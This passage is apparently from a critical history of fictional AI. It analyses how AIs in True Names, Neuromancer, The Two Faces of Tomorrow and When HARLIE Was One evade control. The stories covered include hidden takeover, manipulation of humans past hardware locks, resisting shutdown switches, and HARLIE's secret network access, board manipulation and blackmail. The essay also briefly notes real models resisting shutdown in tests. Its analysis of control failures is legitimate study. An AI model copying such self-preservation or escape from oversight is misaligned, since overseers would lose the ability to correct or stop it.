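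The Slimey Limey, a human thief in the Coven, works very differently from the Mailman. He is draining about three billion dollars from banks that the Mafia has taken over, and hides the money by spreading it over three million accounts, one of them his own. (SFcrowsnest wrongly attributes this theft to the Mailman.) Pollack immediately says he could get close to identifying the Limey from the list of accounts. Stolen money has to end up with somebody, whereas a rewritten rule can benefit thousands of people who know nothing about it, and its author does not need to own anything.

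The Mailman also recruits Coven members by offering them great wealth and open political power, which a hacker can't safely have. The first to accept is DON.MAC, a hacker of modest talent who presents himself as a robot. He is supposed to be the secret ruler of Venezuela after a coup there. The second is Wiley J. Bastard, a life-insurance salesman from Peoria in real life. He expects a country of his own but has not yet heard which one.

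Erythrina, one of the Coven's strongest members, learned Wiley's true name months ago and uses it to read everything he sends and receives. She has watched DON.MAC for two thousand hours since the coup without detecting a living person behind the robot. She tells Pollack that the Mailman draws hackers in until it learns their names and then kills them, beginning with the weakest.

If she is right, the Mailman silences DON and also turns the dead man's manner into a "personality simulator", a program that imitates a person in conversation. Such programs are common on the Other Plane. One is a fire creature that guards the castle, which the warlocks named Alan after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. Simulators answer at once but become repetitive if someone talks to them for long. DON's simulator can lobby the other members,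 run defences and fight in real time. The Mailman could not do these jobs itself because it needs hours to reply to a question.

### What the paper records revealed

The discovery starts at the Federal Screw Standards Commission, where a few departments still keep their main records on paper. Somebody notices that decisions issued in the commission's name do not match those records. Investigators compare the computer files with the paper and find that both the data and the decision modules differ. They then check the other older departments that have paper copies and find tampering in about thirty per cent of the modules. One agent tells Pollack that a large team of technicians and lawyers would need months to make just the changes investigators have found.

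Nobody can say what share of modules is corrupt in the rest of the government. If the Mailman ignored paper records when it chose its targets, about thirty per cent of the newer departments' modules are probably corrupt too. If it knew which departments could check their programs and tended to avoid them, the share is higher. The Mailman could also have altered any electronic backup, so the screw commission's files are useful because no network reaches them.

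Paper records could reveal the tampering but not who was responsible. The agents linked the tampering to the Mailman only when they caught the Mailman trying to break into the National Security Agency (NSA), which, like the armed forces, runs its own separate systems. At first they tell Pollack that the military is untouched. Virginia later suspects that the failed break-in was a decoy, and the end of the story supports her suspicion, because the Mailman turns out to be deep inside the military network.

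### The hunt and the battle

Erythrina argues that simulators and other ordinary programs do all the Mailman's quick work, but whoever is behind them always takes at least an hour to answer. A relay satellite in high orbit adds only a fraction of a second, and a colony as far away as the Moon would add less than three seconds to an exchange. A signal that takes half an hour each way must come from about 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which fits the far side of the asteroid belt, where no human has been. She therefore proposes that the Mailman is an alien scout, sent to take over a young civilization through its computers because an invasion fleet would cost too much.

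Pollack doubts that aliens are involved, but he believes the danger is real. The day after he and Erythrina leave the castle by her secret exit, he finds a message from the Mailman that mentions the exit and threatens to kill them both. He persuades Virginia to give him and Erythrina access to federal systems. The Mailman, or one of its programs, responds by firing a Japanese launch laser at a communications satellite that Pollack and Erythrina have just left.

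They use the government's passwords to search five years of space transmissions in three minutes and find no hidden signal. They then take over more and more computers across North America, until the machines are doing part of their thinking and they can follow the whole continent's telephone calls, payments and air traffic. The trail leads into the military network, so they break into that too.

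By now their employers fear them more than they fear the Mailman. The government sends helicopter gunships to Pollack's house, and he reroutes them to bomb an empty stretch of the Pacific. When a laser satellite takes aim at the house, he finds that something stronger than him already controls it. Erythrina destroys the satellite with a second one, and she and Pollack recognize their opponent as DON.MAC.

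DON suggests that the three of them rule together, and detonates three warheads in their silos in Utah to show what they could do. He points out that the government can't safely let Pollack live, and Pollack finds this hard to dispute. Erythrina has been studying DON's style and announces that he is a simulator with no person behind him. DON cuts off the power to the suburb of Providence, Rhode Island, where she lives. She still has a battery and can see a military radio tower from her window, but Pollack needs her name and address to reconnect her through it. She hesitates, then tells him. From a Japanese data centre she attacks DON while he is finishing Pollack off, and the two of them erase copy after copy of the simulator until the remaining ones have no computers to run on.

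While repairing the damage, they find hundreds of trillions of bytes of code deep in the military network, tens of thousands of times as much as P-1 held. The code has no function they can see. They overwrite it with random data and move on, not knowing that they have killed the Mailman.

### An abandoned project

Pollack gets the explanation ten weeks later, during a worldwide depression that the battle helped to cause. The Limey, who has warned Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active, says its style reminds him of Erythrina. Pollack goes to her building in Providence with a pistol, which the security guards take from him. Erythrina turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman with a failing memory who once worked on the control programs for orbital weapons.

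She tells him that about ten years earlier an NSA team tried to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a small "kernel" that was neither very capable nor very aware. It was meant to run inside large systems and slowly gain power and awareness, regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. The managers cancelled the project because it reminded them of Frankenstein, or at least threatened their own positions. The program was also slow and expensive, and took up a huge amount of storage.

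Erythrina says she traced the Mailman back to this project from the remains of its code, but she is guessing about how it survived. She says researchers are careless about anything outside their immediate work, and that her own team used to lose thousands of megabytes in the gaps between databases. She thinks somebody probably left a copy of the kernel running, and that it grew because its designers had built it to grow and because the networks around it became more powerful.

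Her guess is plausible given what the kernel was for. A program that keeps working through its operators' mistakes and changes of policy will also keep working after they cancel it, unless somebody finds and deletes every copy. The NSA team had designed it to run without supervision, so nobody expected reports from it or missed them when they didn't come. P-1 also started as a small program that its author believed was gone, but P-1 had to break into each new computer. The kernel was designed to live inside the kind of system it eventually took over. (What it was trying to protect, and from whom, belongs with the other programs' motives.)

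SFcrowsnest complains that the unmasking lacks the impact it deserves. It is certainly quiet, since the reader learns who the villain was from a conversation on a sofa, after the heroes have erased it without noticing.

### Fifteen to twenty hours of thought

According to Erythrina, the Mailman's programs had been running for "several years", but it had only fifteen or twenty hours of human-like self-awareness. If several years means three, or about 26,300 hours, the Mailman needs 22 to 29 minutes for each second of conscious thought, so an hour's delay gives it two or three seconds to think.

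The threat that Pollack receives fits these figures well. A person would take about 25 seconds to say its 63 words. The Mailman would need nine to twelve hours, and Pollack finds the message the next day. Replies of several thousand words are harder to explain. A week would give the Mailman six to eight minutes of thought, enough for perhaps 1,000 words at the pace of speech. Either ordinary programs wrote much of the text, or the Mailman had become faster than its lifetime average by the time it joined the Coven. The second is quite likely, because both the kernel and the networks were growing.

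The figures also show that the Mailman can have attended to very little of the takeover. Fifteen to twenty hours is about one long waking day, and the changes investigators found in the older departments alone would have taken a human team months. Unconscious programs must have made nearly all of them. Abbate, in *True Risks?*, observes that scarce computing power slows the Mailman's growth and forces the government to lend the two hackers its machines. If the conscious part had run as fast as a person, the Mailman could have answered Erythrina's moves as she made them instead of leaving the fight to a simulator whose habits exposed it.

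Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, returned to the idea of a human-like mind on weak hardware, which could exist if people accepted that it would be "literally slow". By then he thought this far-fetched, because he expected the software to take a lot of trial and error, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. He worried more about the opposite case, a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers and so has years of its own time to talk its way out. The Mailman has no such advantage over its opponents, and it gets as far as it does because for years nobody knows to look for it.

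### Why it passes for a person

The warlocks do not recognize the Mailman as a program because it replies too slowly for them to test it in conversation. They expect a program to give itself away if they keep it talking, as the simulators on the Other Plane do. Pollack argues that a more convincing program is not feasible, because one that really was a person would need enormous databases and could not respond in real time on existing processors. As he speaks, he realizes that he has just described the Mailman.

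A slow reply can mean that the message travelled a long way or that the sender took a long time to think. Humans on Earth reply within seconds, so Erythrina considered only distance. But distance should delay every message by about the same amount, and the Mailman took anything from an hour to a week to reply. She decided that the Mailman was adding extra delays to hide the changing distance between the Earth and the asteroids, which let her theory fit almost any pattern of delays. If she had compared them with the length of the replies or the difficulty of the questions, she might have noticed that the delays reflected the time the Mailman spent thinking.

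The Mailman's fast programs also helped disguise it. When the teleprinter first came to the castle, a simulated driver and loader delivered it in a van and answered all of Alan's questions correctly. Human warlocks use simulators for chores too, so these two looked like the work of a skilled person.

Vinge got the idea for the novella when he pretended to be a program himself. He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary* that this happened in 1978 or 1979, when his university had acquired a small computer with a few dial-in lines and he was connecting from home over a 300-baud modem. A stranger started typing to him through a program called Talk. In his account in The New York Times' *A Scientist's Art* (2001), each tried to work out the other's true name until Vinge gave up and said he had to go, because he was really a personality simulator and would give himself away if he kept talking. Afterwards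 he realized that he "had just lived a science fiction story".

Vinge had jokingly posed as a program and had to leave before anyone saw through it. The Mailman is the reverse, a program that people take for a person because it never stays to chat. When Kelly asked how the story had held up after fourteen years, Vinge said he had done well on the technical side. He pointed to the online text games of the time, where some participants were programs, a few of them very good.

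### Two people with the same power

After the battle, Pollack and Erythrina control every connected computer on and near the Earth. They can see each payment, ship and aircraft, and can change almost anything they see. Erythrina says they could rule, and has already simulated it. They would have to destroy at least four cities, perhaps six, to make the military units outside the network submit, and more if there are command centres they have not found. After that they would need a secret police. They agree they would end up worse than the existing government, and give the power back.

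Pollack and his ally give up their power voluntarily. Pollack does so knowing that the government may kill him, although he first misdirects the soldiers looking for his house and arranges terms of surrender. By then, their fight with DON has taken over nearly all the world's connected computing power, frozen telephone service and left thousands of aircraft circling without air traffic control. The Mailman has arranged a coup and at least one murder, but most people are first harmed by the fight to remove it.

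As Pollack gives up his new abilities one by one, he notices that Erythrina is taking longer than she needs to give up hers. He realizes that one person could rule as easily as two, and he no longer has the strength to stop her. A moment later she gives up her abilities too. He is relieved to be alive, and even more relieved that she is still the person he thought she was.

His suspicion was partly right. In those extra minutes she studied the remains of the Mailman and learned how to adapt its kernel to hold a human personality. She has been copying herself into it ever since, and this is the presence the Limey detected. She admits to Pollack that she is, in a way, what he came to Providence to kill, and that he could probably still stop her. He decides not to. He thinks every species must depend on the goodwill of one or two people for a few years or decades, and he is thankful that it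 was her and not the Mailman.

Pollack has good reasons to trust Erythrina, since she has turned down absolute power once and gave up her name to save both their lives. However, he makes the decision alone, in one afternoon, about someone he is very fond of. Virginia had tried to prevent this by allowing only one of them on the Other Plane at a time, so that she could use each against the other, and by bugging the apartment in Providence. But Erythrina has tampered with the bugs, so while she explains her plans to Pollack, the agents hear a tearful conversation between two old friends.

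## Do laws and off switches hold the programs?

Virginia has to improvise her safeguards because nobody planned for the Mailman. In three other novels, people have controls ready in advance. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an international law limits how intelligent an AI can become. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists test an off switch before the world has to rely on one. The simplest control is in David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), where the company can stop paying for the machine.

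### The Turing Registry

Gibson's hero, the hacker Case, learns the law from Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead colleague's mind. An international body, the Turing Registry, monitors AIs and has its own police. An AI may work as hard as it likes for its owner, but the Registry will wipe it the moment it starts finding ways to make itself smarter. Dixie says every AI has an "electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead" for this purpose.

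The Tessier-Ashpool family owns the mainframe and software of Wintermute, one of the two central AIs in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. But AIs can also hold citizenship under a law that the William Gibson Wiki identifies as the Act of '53, and Wintermute is a Swiss citizen. Dixie compares this to owning someone's brain and knowledge while their thoughts have Swiss citizenship. He doesn't think citizenship will help the AI much.

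The tightest control is in the hardware. Wintermute can plan and improvise, but it lacks the settled personality of the family's second AI, Neuromancer. Wintermute wants to join with Neuromancer but needs people to help. Someone has to break through the defences around the two machines while someone else gives a secret word to an ornate, head-shaped terminal in the middle of the villa. Wintermute cannot know the word, and it tells Case that even if he learned it and said it aloud, Wintermute could not take it in. This control is stronger than an ordinary password because a program cannot guess a word it cannot recognize.

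Marie-France Tessier, one of the company's two founders, had both AIs built. According to Taciuch's *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, she meant the family to merge with them into a single mind, and the Turing police apparently would not allow it. After her husband, Ashpool, murdered her, the family lost interest in the plan, but the AIs did not.

### Wintermute's employees

Wintermute needs human hands and a human voice, so it recruits a team. It starts with Willis Corto, an American officer who lost his mind after a disastrous raid on Russia. Wintermute reaches him through a computer-based treatment in a French hospital and gives him a new personality, Armitage, who has money, a military manner and no private life.

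Armitage does the hiring. Case's former employers have damaged his nerves with a poison so that he can no longer work as a hacker. Armitage pays surgeons to repair the nerves, but also has them put sacs of the same poison in Case's arteries. The sacs are slowly dissolving, and Case needs Armitage to have them removed. Armitage also recruits Molly, a mercenary, and Peter Riviera, an illusionist and drug addict who enjoys betraying people. Most of them don't know at first who is paying. Easterbrook (1992) points out in *The Arc of Our Destruction* that when Molly later kills Ashpool, she is working for machines that he owns.

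Wintermute treats these people as equipment. Years earlier, it got an eight-year-old boy to leave a key to the villa in a place where it could be found later, then had him killed so that nobody else would learn where the key was. When Armitage's personality breaks down and Corto comes back, convinced that he is still escaping from Russia, Wintermute ejects him into space.

The law does cover human accomplices. Three Turing agents catch Case in Freeside, the orbital resort that adjoins the villa, and arrest him for conspiring to make an AI more powerful. The charge is accurate, but Freeside is full of automatic machinery, and Wintermute uses some of it, including a gardening robot, to kill all three agents as they lead Case away.

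That leaves the device wired to Wintermute. Nobody sets it off, and Gibson gives no clear reason. The Registry's agents knew enough to arrest Case, so their headquarters presumably knew which AI he was working for. This is the least convincing part of the plot, at least as an account of how the law fails.

Dixie has already noticed a more believable weakness. He tells Case that he can't see how anyone would distinguish the parent company's moves from the AI's own. Companies in Gibson's world routinely hire criminals, buy military software and break into each other's computers, so when Wintermute does the same with Tessier-Ashpool's money, it looks like ordinary business. The Registry is watching for an AI that makes itself smarter, but until the last few minutes Wintermute doesn't do this itself and pays other people to prepare the change.

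### The word

By the time the team reaches the villa, Neuromancer is its strongest opponent. Neuromancer does not want to merge, and it traps Case on a simulated beach with a copy of Linda Lee, his dead girlfriend, hoping he will stay. Taciuch suggests that Neuromancer may simply want to survive, because it has a personality. Case leaves the beach and goes back to work.

3Jane, the founders' cloned daughter, knows the word, which is three musical notes. Riviera was supposed to charm it out of her, but he changes sides. She is bored and unhappy, and Case finally gets it from her by asking what will ever change in her life if she refuses.

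The hardware lock works as designed, since Wintermute never learns the word. But Wintermute only has to arrange for someone who knows the word to be at the terminal and willing to reveal it.

The two AIs merge, and the combined AI tells Case that it is now the whole network. When he asks whether it is running the world, it says that things aren't different. It has found another mind of its own kind to talk to. *Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs* (Reiss-Davis, 2005) places the other mind at Alpha Centauri.

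SuperSummary's *Neuromancer* describes the team's mission as creating something that can keep improving itself outside human control. The Turing Registry exists to prevent this, so the law has failed completely. Yet Gibson shows almost no consequences. Case collects his pay and spends part of it on a new pancreas, because Armitage's surgeons had altered the old one so that amphetamines no longer affected him.

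Easterbrook argues that cyberpunk, the style of science fiction that *Neuromancer* made famous, presents itself as a rebellion against corporate power but leaves that power in place. Case is a pawn throughout, and Easterbrook emphasizes that his first act as a free man is to restore his addiction with a new pancreas. Easterbrook calls the AIs "ambiguously emancipated" because their merger carries out a plan that one of the company's founders made for them.

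Easterbrook is right about Case and about the corporations, which carry on as before. His point about the founder also complicates the idea of escape, because Wintermute defies the law and its living owners but does what Marie-France Tessier apparently built it to do. A program can be out of everyone's control and still be following its instructions if the person who gave them is dead. Easterbrook is less persuasive if he means that nothing has changed hands. The Tessier-Ashpools have lost both their AIs, and governments have lost their only means of limiting any AI's growth. He pays little attention to the Registry, perhaps because his subject is the power of companies rather than states.

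### An accident on the Moon

Hogan's novel is about engineers, and it begins with a computer doing a job too well. In the mid-twenty-first century, a network named TITAN manages much of the world's business, including work on the Moon. Some of its computers have just received HESPER, a set of routines that lets them learn on their own. A survey crew on the Moon wants to clear some high ground for a construction project, so they send in their data and ask what equipment is available, expecting earthmovers.

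TITAN already controls a mass driver, a long electromagnetic track that throws lunar rock into space for use in orbit. It changes the driver's aim and bombards the site. This soon levels the ground, but the surveyors are still nearby and barely survive.

The system has not malfunctioned. It found a fast way to do its task, and nobody had told it that bombing people was unacceptable. Researchers would now call this misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims or uses means that its makers did not intend and would not approve. Raymond Dyer, the computer scientist at the centre of the novel, has been working on this problem. His laboratory puts programs in a simulated household to find out whether they can learn what a child picks up about how things work. A Daily Kos discussion of the novel describes the problem as how to give computers common sense. Before the accident, Dyer had assured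 a reporter, Laura Fenning, that there were no serious obstacles ahead.

The government can remove HESPER and accept that TITAN will gradually fall behind people's needs, or leave HESPER in and wait for the next accident. Dyer remembers that biologists once put a dangerous laboratory on a space station so nothing could leak out on Earth, and suggests doing the same with a computer.

### Making a machine that minds

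The authorities take over an almost finished space colony and rename it Janus. It is a wheel about a mile and a half across, with towns, farms and a lake district inside the rim. Two automated factories, which the crew call Detroit and Pittsburgh, sit on its axle. A computer complex named Spartacus, after the leader of the slave revolt against Rome, will run the colony. A few thousand people, most of them soldiers, will live there and try to switch Spartacus off.

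In the extracts that Baen Books publishes, the scientists want to know how well Spartacus will develop its defences if they keep showing it that it is vulnerable. They are not looking for a way to destroy it, and a machine that has never met a threat would be very easy to turn off once. They have to switch parts of it off and then on again, because a machine that stays off cannot learn from the experience. They compare the process to giving a dog an itch.

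Spartacus also needs a motive. In Baen Books's extract from chapter 17, a group under Kim, one of Dyer's researchers, tests a way of giving a program an instinct. The researchers give a machine two sets of tasks and label one as more important. They also build in an urge to do the less important set, and the urge grows each time the machine puts those tasks off. A normal computer would keep doing the important work. After twenty hours on its own, this one puts the less important tasks first. It has not worked on its main task for over an hour, and it ignores an override command that Dyer types.

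P-1 also stopped obeying the kill command of its author, Gregory Burgess, but he did not intend this. Kim's group has worked for months to produce such disobedience, and Dyer congratulates her on finishing ahead of schedule. He says people are still in charge as long as they can keep switching the program off. Kim, who has just asked him why anyone would create an enemy and then make bombs for it to throw, turns it off with an ordinary switch.

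Dyer answers that nobody can guarantee TITAN will never develop such a drive by itself. On Janus, the scientists will assume the worst has already happened and find out whether they can cope. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but it cannot show how likely TITAN is to turn against anyone.

### Frank Wescott and the widget machine

Frank Wescott, a member of the team who is an expert at finding faults in programs, thinks the whole thing is a waste of money. He says that if a machine's power runs through a manual switch, the machine cannot stop a person from throwing it. His colleague Fred Hayes sets up a demonstration in which a small factory machine on a bench makes metal parts while a second computer supervises it. Hayes invites the others to stop the machine.

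When somebody pulls out a component, a flying repair drone the size of a large tin can leaves its rack on the wall, plugs in a new one and returns. Wescott then disconnects the machine from its supervisor, so that the supervisor will not detect what he does next, and removes a second component. More drones arrive, inspect the damage and repair everything. He throws away a cable, and they fit a spare. He removes the main motor, and a drone like a small forklift brings another. He takes an axe to the strip in the wall that carries power and data, and the drones lay a new one.

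Wescott finally wins by disabling the supervising computer. But as the others realize, a network the size of TITAN would have thousands of computers that could take over the supervisor's job. His argument about the switch is still correct but incomplete. He had not considered that a machine with hands can undo whatever a person does to it, so switching it off becomes a contest over who can last longer.

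### What the team predicted

Melvin Krantz, who helps run the project, explains the plan to the military officers in another extract from Baen Books. Ten main processors do Spartacus's higher thinking. If the crew can shut those down, the lights and air will stay on, much as an unconscious person keeps breathing. The crew will start by cutting power to one processor at a time, and will use stronger methods only if Spartacus finds a way to counter the cuts.

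The team expects to lose the opening phase. Spartacus can monitor every connection on the station and reroute power far faster than people can block the old route. The crew will then use manual switches, one for each processor, that rerouting can't get around. To restore power, Spartacus would have to send drones to build a physical bypass. That would be a great advance, because the program would have understood that its trouble came from a particular place in the world outside it.

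Krantz is sure that a few thousand people can pull a system apart faster than drones can rebuild it, so if Spartacus only repaired each break and waited for the next, the humans would win and the experiment would end. A cleverer program might reason that whatever causes the damage has to reach the switch, and block the way. The crew has armed drones ready for that case. When a colonel asks what happens if Spartacus attacks people, Krantz is irritated. He thinks there is only a remote possibility that it will ever conceive of humans as an adversary.

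The final measure within the rules is to cut all power to Spartacus. Spartacus and its machinery run on solar energy, which the crew could shut off because a separate fusion reactor can supply the life support. General Linsay, who commands the soldiers, says that people could also take every measure up to this point on Earth. If the crew has to go further, the humans have lost, and nobody should risk giving TITAN abilities like those of Spartacus.

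The remaining measures are meant only to save the people on board. Ships waiting nearby will fire missiles at the station's solar dishes, and will do so automatically if they lose contact. If that fails, everyone will leave the station.

Krantz tells the officers that the standby reactor guarantees humans the last round. In a lecture on the station's layout, which Baen Books also reprints, a trainee correctly answers that the reactor is in Detroit, the fully automated factory. Nobody at the briefing mentions that the crew's final advantage therefore depends on a building full of machines under Spartacus's control.

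A human victory would also prove only a limited amount. If Spartacus failed to protect itself, Krantz says, people could conclude that they were in good shape for "quite a few years to come". The time limit is fair, because the result would apply only to machines about as capable as Spartacus. A defeat would be more informative, because one program that beats every safeguard on the list is enough to show that the list is inadequate, whatever later programs are like.

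### Why the fighting stops

Life on Janus is pleasant at first, and according to Daily Kos, the station runs so well that it makes a strong case for using such systems on Earth. Then the crew begins to interfere with Spartacus, which does not know what people are and at first responds with repairs. Gradually it works out that something outside it is causing the faults and starts to deal with the cause. People die, and the conflict goes well beyond what Krantz thought likely. Spartacus gets past the safeguards that engineers could have copied on Earth, so by Linsay's rule the humans have lost.

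Yukinobu Hoshino later adapted the novel as a comic. Near the end, according to the publisher's summary in Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, Spartacus has cut the humans' communications and put a barrier around its own systems, and the military is discussing a nuclear plan called "Omega". The officers' briefing had included no such plan, although the publisher's description in *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan, 2015), which reprints the novel, mentions destroying the station if Spartacus gets out of hand.

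Spartacus has been treating the moving shapes on the station as a source of damage. It ends the fighting because it comes to understand that they are thinking beings trying to survive, as it is. Dark Horse's summary similarly describes Dyer and the computer each wondering about the other's nature and motives.

Daily Kos finds the happy ending consistent with the story, though achieved against nearly impossible odds. Both judgements seem fair. A program that could discover switches, and then the people behind them, might well go on to discover that those people have minds. But it could understand that they want to live without caring whether they do. Wintermute understands people very well and uses that knowledge to manipulate them. Hogan's ending requires Spartacus to care, and nothing in the team's design ensured that it would. Kim's group had given it an instinct to protect its own survival,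 but not anyone else's.

Dyer's experiment was meant to find out whether people could always switch such a system off, and it showed that they could not. The characters prefer the result they do get, a system that they no longer have a reason to switch off. Anyone who wanted to repeat that result with TITAN would have to hope that it reached the same conclusion as the test system, which did so only after people had died.

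### HARLIE and the board

At first, the company in *When HARLIE Was One* wants to shut down its self-aware computer because it earns nothing, not because anyone fears it. HARLIE, short for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents, talks to a psychologist, David Auberson, and writes strange poetry. According to Novotny (2019), in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, a new director, Carl Elzer, suggests shutting HARLIE down and selling the parts to recover some of the shareholders' money, and the chairman, Dorne, agrees. They ask Auberson to show that HARLIE can make a profit, but they have already decided to shut it down.

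In principle, the company's control over HARLIE is the most complete in the three novels. The company owns the machine, the building and the electricity. It can decide to shut HARLIE down without detecting any misconduct, so HARLIE cannot avoid the decision by behaving well or by hiding.

Auberson tells HARLIE that it needs to justify its cost, and HARLIE takes this literally. It designs a new machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device or G.O.D., which is supposed to have access to all knowledge and solve any problem it is given. The specifications cover every detail of how to build it and fill 180,000 feet of printout, or about 196,000 eleven-inch pages. A director reading one page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 400 working days to read them. The proposal causes an uproar in the company's offices across the country, and the board has to vote on it even though no member can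 have read it in full.

Auberson finds out that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. It has also encouraged a romance between him and Annie Stimson, the chairman's executive secretary, and has been writing secretly to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose discovery made HARLIE possible. Auberson and the engineer Don Handley begin to worry that the machine is out of control while they are trying to save it.

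At the board meeting, Auberson is sure that HARLIE is finished. Then Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder, and he bullies the directors into approving the G.O.D. machine. Auberson had imagined that the machine would save humanity, but he and his colleagues discover afterwards that it will mainly be useful to HARLIE. Novotny concludes that HARLIE has been secretly controlling events all along.

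The new project protects HARLIE better than a promise from the board would have. Before the vote, the directors could have cut HARLIE to save money. Now the company has committed itself to an enormous machine that HARLIE designed for its own use, and closing HARLIE would mean writing off that investment. According to the Worlds Without End synopsis, the money people would pull the plug unless HARLIE could do something worthwhile. The directors had meant this condition as a formality, but HARLIE learned from it what it had to do to survive.

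HARLIE works on the people who decide whether to switch it off, while Spartacus interferes with the switch itself. Much of what HARLIE does is ordinary behaviour for an employee whose department is about to close, such as writing an ambitious proposal and finding an ally with votes. The secrecy and the reprogrammed computers are harder to excuse. In the 1988 edition, for which Gerrold rewrote much of the book, HARLIE also resorts to blackmail, which angers Auberson.

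Kroft's shares are a weak point in the story. If no large shareholder had happened to owe part of his scientific reputation to HARLIE, the board could have accepted the printout from Auberson and still sold HARLIE's parts. HARLIE may have chosen Kroft because of the shares, but Kroft already owned them.

### Do the plots need control to fail?

The table puts these three novels beside three stories from earlier in this history.

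| Story | Method of control | Weak point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | Censor circuits, and unplugging the machine | Nobody knows which machine is at fault | A repairman finds Joe and unplugs it |
| *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) | The owners decide to close the project | HARLIE can influence the people who decide | The board funds HARLIE's own design |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | The author sends a routine to destroy the program | The program has learned to hide | P-1 spreads, and some part of it outlives an attack by soldiers |
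| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) | A test on an isolated station, with switches and missiles | Spartacus can repair and defend itself | The humans fail to switch it off, and it stops fighting |
| *True Names* (1981) | Managers cancel the project | Somebody probably left a copy running | Two hackers erase the program without recognizing it |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Law, police, a destructive device and a secret word | Wintermute can hire and manipulate people | The two AIs merge, and the law no longer limits them |

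The planned control fails in five of the six stories. The exception is "A Logic Named Joe," in which a repairman unplugs the machine, but only after its censor circuits have failed.

This is very weak evidence of how often such controls would fail outside fiction. If Case had turned down the job, or Elzer had sold HARLIE for parts, there would have been no novel. The emergency stop at Xerox worked the first time anyone needed it, and it got a few paragraphs in a technical paper. Writers and readers both prefer stories in which the switch fails, so a count of failures in memorable stories mostly reflects that preference. Evidence about real systems has to come from testing them, and researchers have since run some tests in which language models resisted shutdown.

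A plot only needs trouble that lasts until near the end, though, so the author can choose whether control fails for good. Leinster puts everything back as it was, with Joe in the cellar. Gibson lets the AI go free and lose interest in people. Hogan has the humans and the program make peace. These endings are better evidence of what each writer expected or hoped for than the failures in the middle.

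Some of the weak points, such as the Registry's unused device and Kroft's shares, owe much to the plot. But a real regulator might struggle to tell what a company has decided from what its software has done in the company's name, and a real board might approve a proposal too long to read. Neither problem depends on the program being unusually clever.

Hogan comes closest to giving the humans a fair chance, because his characters say beforehand what would count as winning. They would have won if Spartacus had kept mending the same broken connection until everyone was satisfied that it would never do anything else. Hayes admits before they leave Earth that he would be "very disappointed in it" if that happened.

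## Why do the programs seek power?

Spartacus defends itself because Kim's group gave it an instinct to. Nobody deliberately gives most of the other programs such an instinct, so the writers had to find another reason for them to want computers, money or control of governments. This motive affects the plot because it determines what would satisfy the program, whom it will deal with and when it becomes dangerous.

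### Hunger and fear

Gregory Burgess told his program, P-1, to acquire storage and avoid detection. When P-1 later contacts him, it explains that these rules were enough like hunger and fear for it to begin developing a mind once it had captured enough machines to hold one.

Gregory never specified how much storage would be enough, so we would expect P-1 to keep growing as long as there are computers left to take. We would also expect it to bargain when people can supply something it can't take for itself, and to turn violent when somebody threatens to expose it or cut it off. Most of the book fits these predictions. P-1 pays for a company because only people can build the Crysto memory, and it kills Burke, the investigator who traced it.

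Hunger and fear explain the ending less well. They would not make P-1 let soldiers into the building to avoid more deaths, and it gains no storage or safety by blowing up the site after the soldiers kill Gregory. By then P-1 seems to care about him, which neither rule explains.

HARLIE fears being shut down but has little desire for power for its own sake. A guarantee that the company would keep it running should satisfy it, though a later board could withdraw that guarantee.

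### A guard that makes no exceptions

The Mailman grew out of a National Security Agency project to protect computer systems automatically. Near the end of Vinge's novella, Erythrina tells Pollack that the Mailman "was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system from everyone, including its owners.

Taken literally, that assignment makes the owners the main danger, because they can rewrite the program or cut its power. The agency's managers had already cancelled it. Erythrina suspects that the Mailman would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail to force the rest of the world to obey.

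A guard of this kind could stop seeking power once nobody could interfere with the system. In Vinge's story, it would nearly have to rule the world to reach that point, because military units outside the network can still bomb the computers inside it. The guard also cannot keep a bargain for long, since any hacker skilled enough to help it is skilled enough to harm it. This fits Erythrina's belief that the Mailman kills its recruits once it has learned their names, and it suggests that Pollack and Erythrina were right to distrust DON.MAC's offer to share power.

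Colossus has a similar assignment, to prevent war, and it too concludes that it has to control the people it protects. It can threaten them openly from the start because its makers gave it control of missiles, while the Mailman has to work in secret until it has missiles too.

### Wintermute has a finishing line

Marie-France Tessier built Wintermute to want a merger with Neuromancer, a goal that can be completed. A program with such a goal should bargain with anyone who can help and kill anyone in the way, then lose interest in both once it succeeds. Wintermute roughly follows this pattern, and Case is paid for his help.

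But humanity is also lucky. The merger replaces Wintermute with a different AI, and Wintermute's motive gives no indication of what its successor will want. Gibson could have given the new AI any ambition without contradicting the earlier story.

### Domino does as it is told

In Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977), set around the year 2000, Laurent Michaelmas is one of the most trusted television reporters alive. He secretly runs the world through Domino, a self-aware program that nobody else knows exists. Domino began as a modest telephone device he made in his youth and can now get into any networked machine.

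Antick Musings' *Michaelmas by Algis Budrys* (2022) describes how Michaelmas has spent a couple of decades nudging events in the direction he wants. He exposes corruption and quietly ruins extremists. The Soviet Union still exists, but the Cold War has almost died down, and crews from rival countries fly together on large space missions.

Then an American astronaut who supposedly died in a crash turns up alive at a scientist's compound in Switzerland. His return threatens to revive national rivalries over a joint expedition to the outer planets. Michaelmas goes to cover the story and, with Domino's help, traces the trouble to an extraterrestrial presence. Budrys explains little about it. In a 1981 essay collected in *A Budrys Miscellany* (Budrys, 2020), he says he expected science fiction fans to work out the rest for themselves. The ending put off nearly all the science fiction reviewers,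 but *Newsweek* loved the book.

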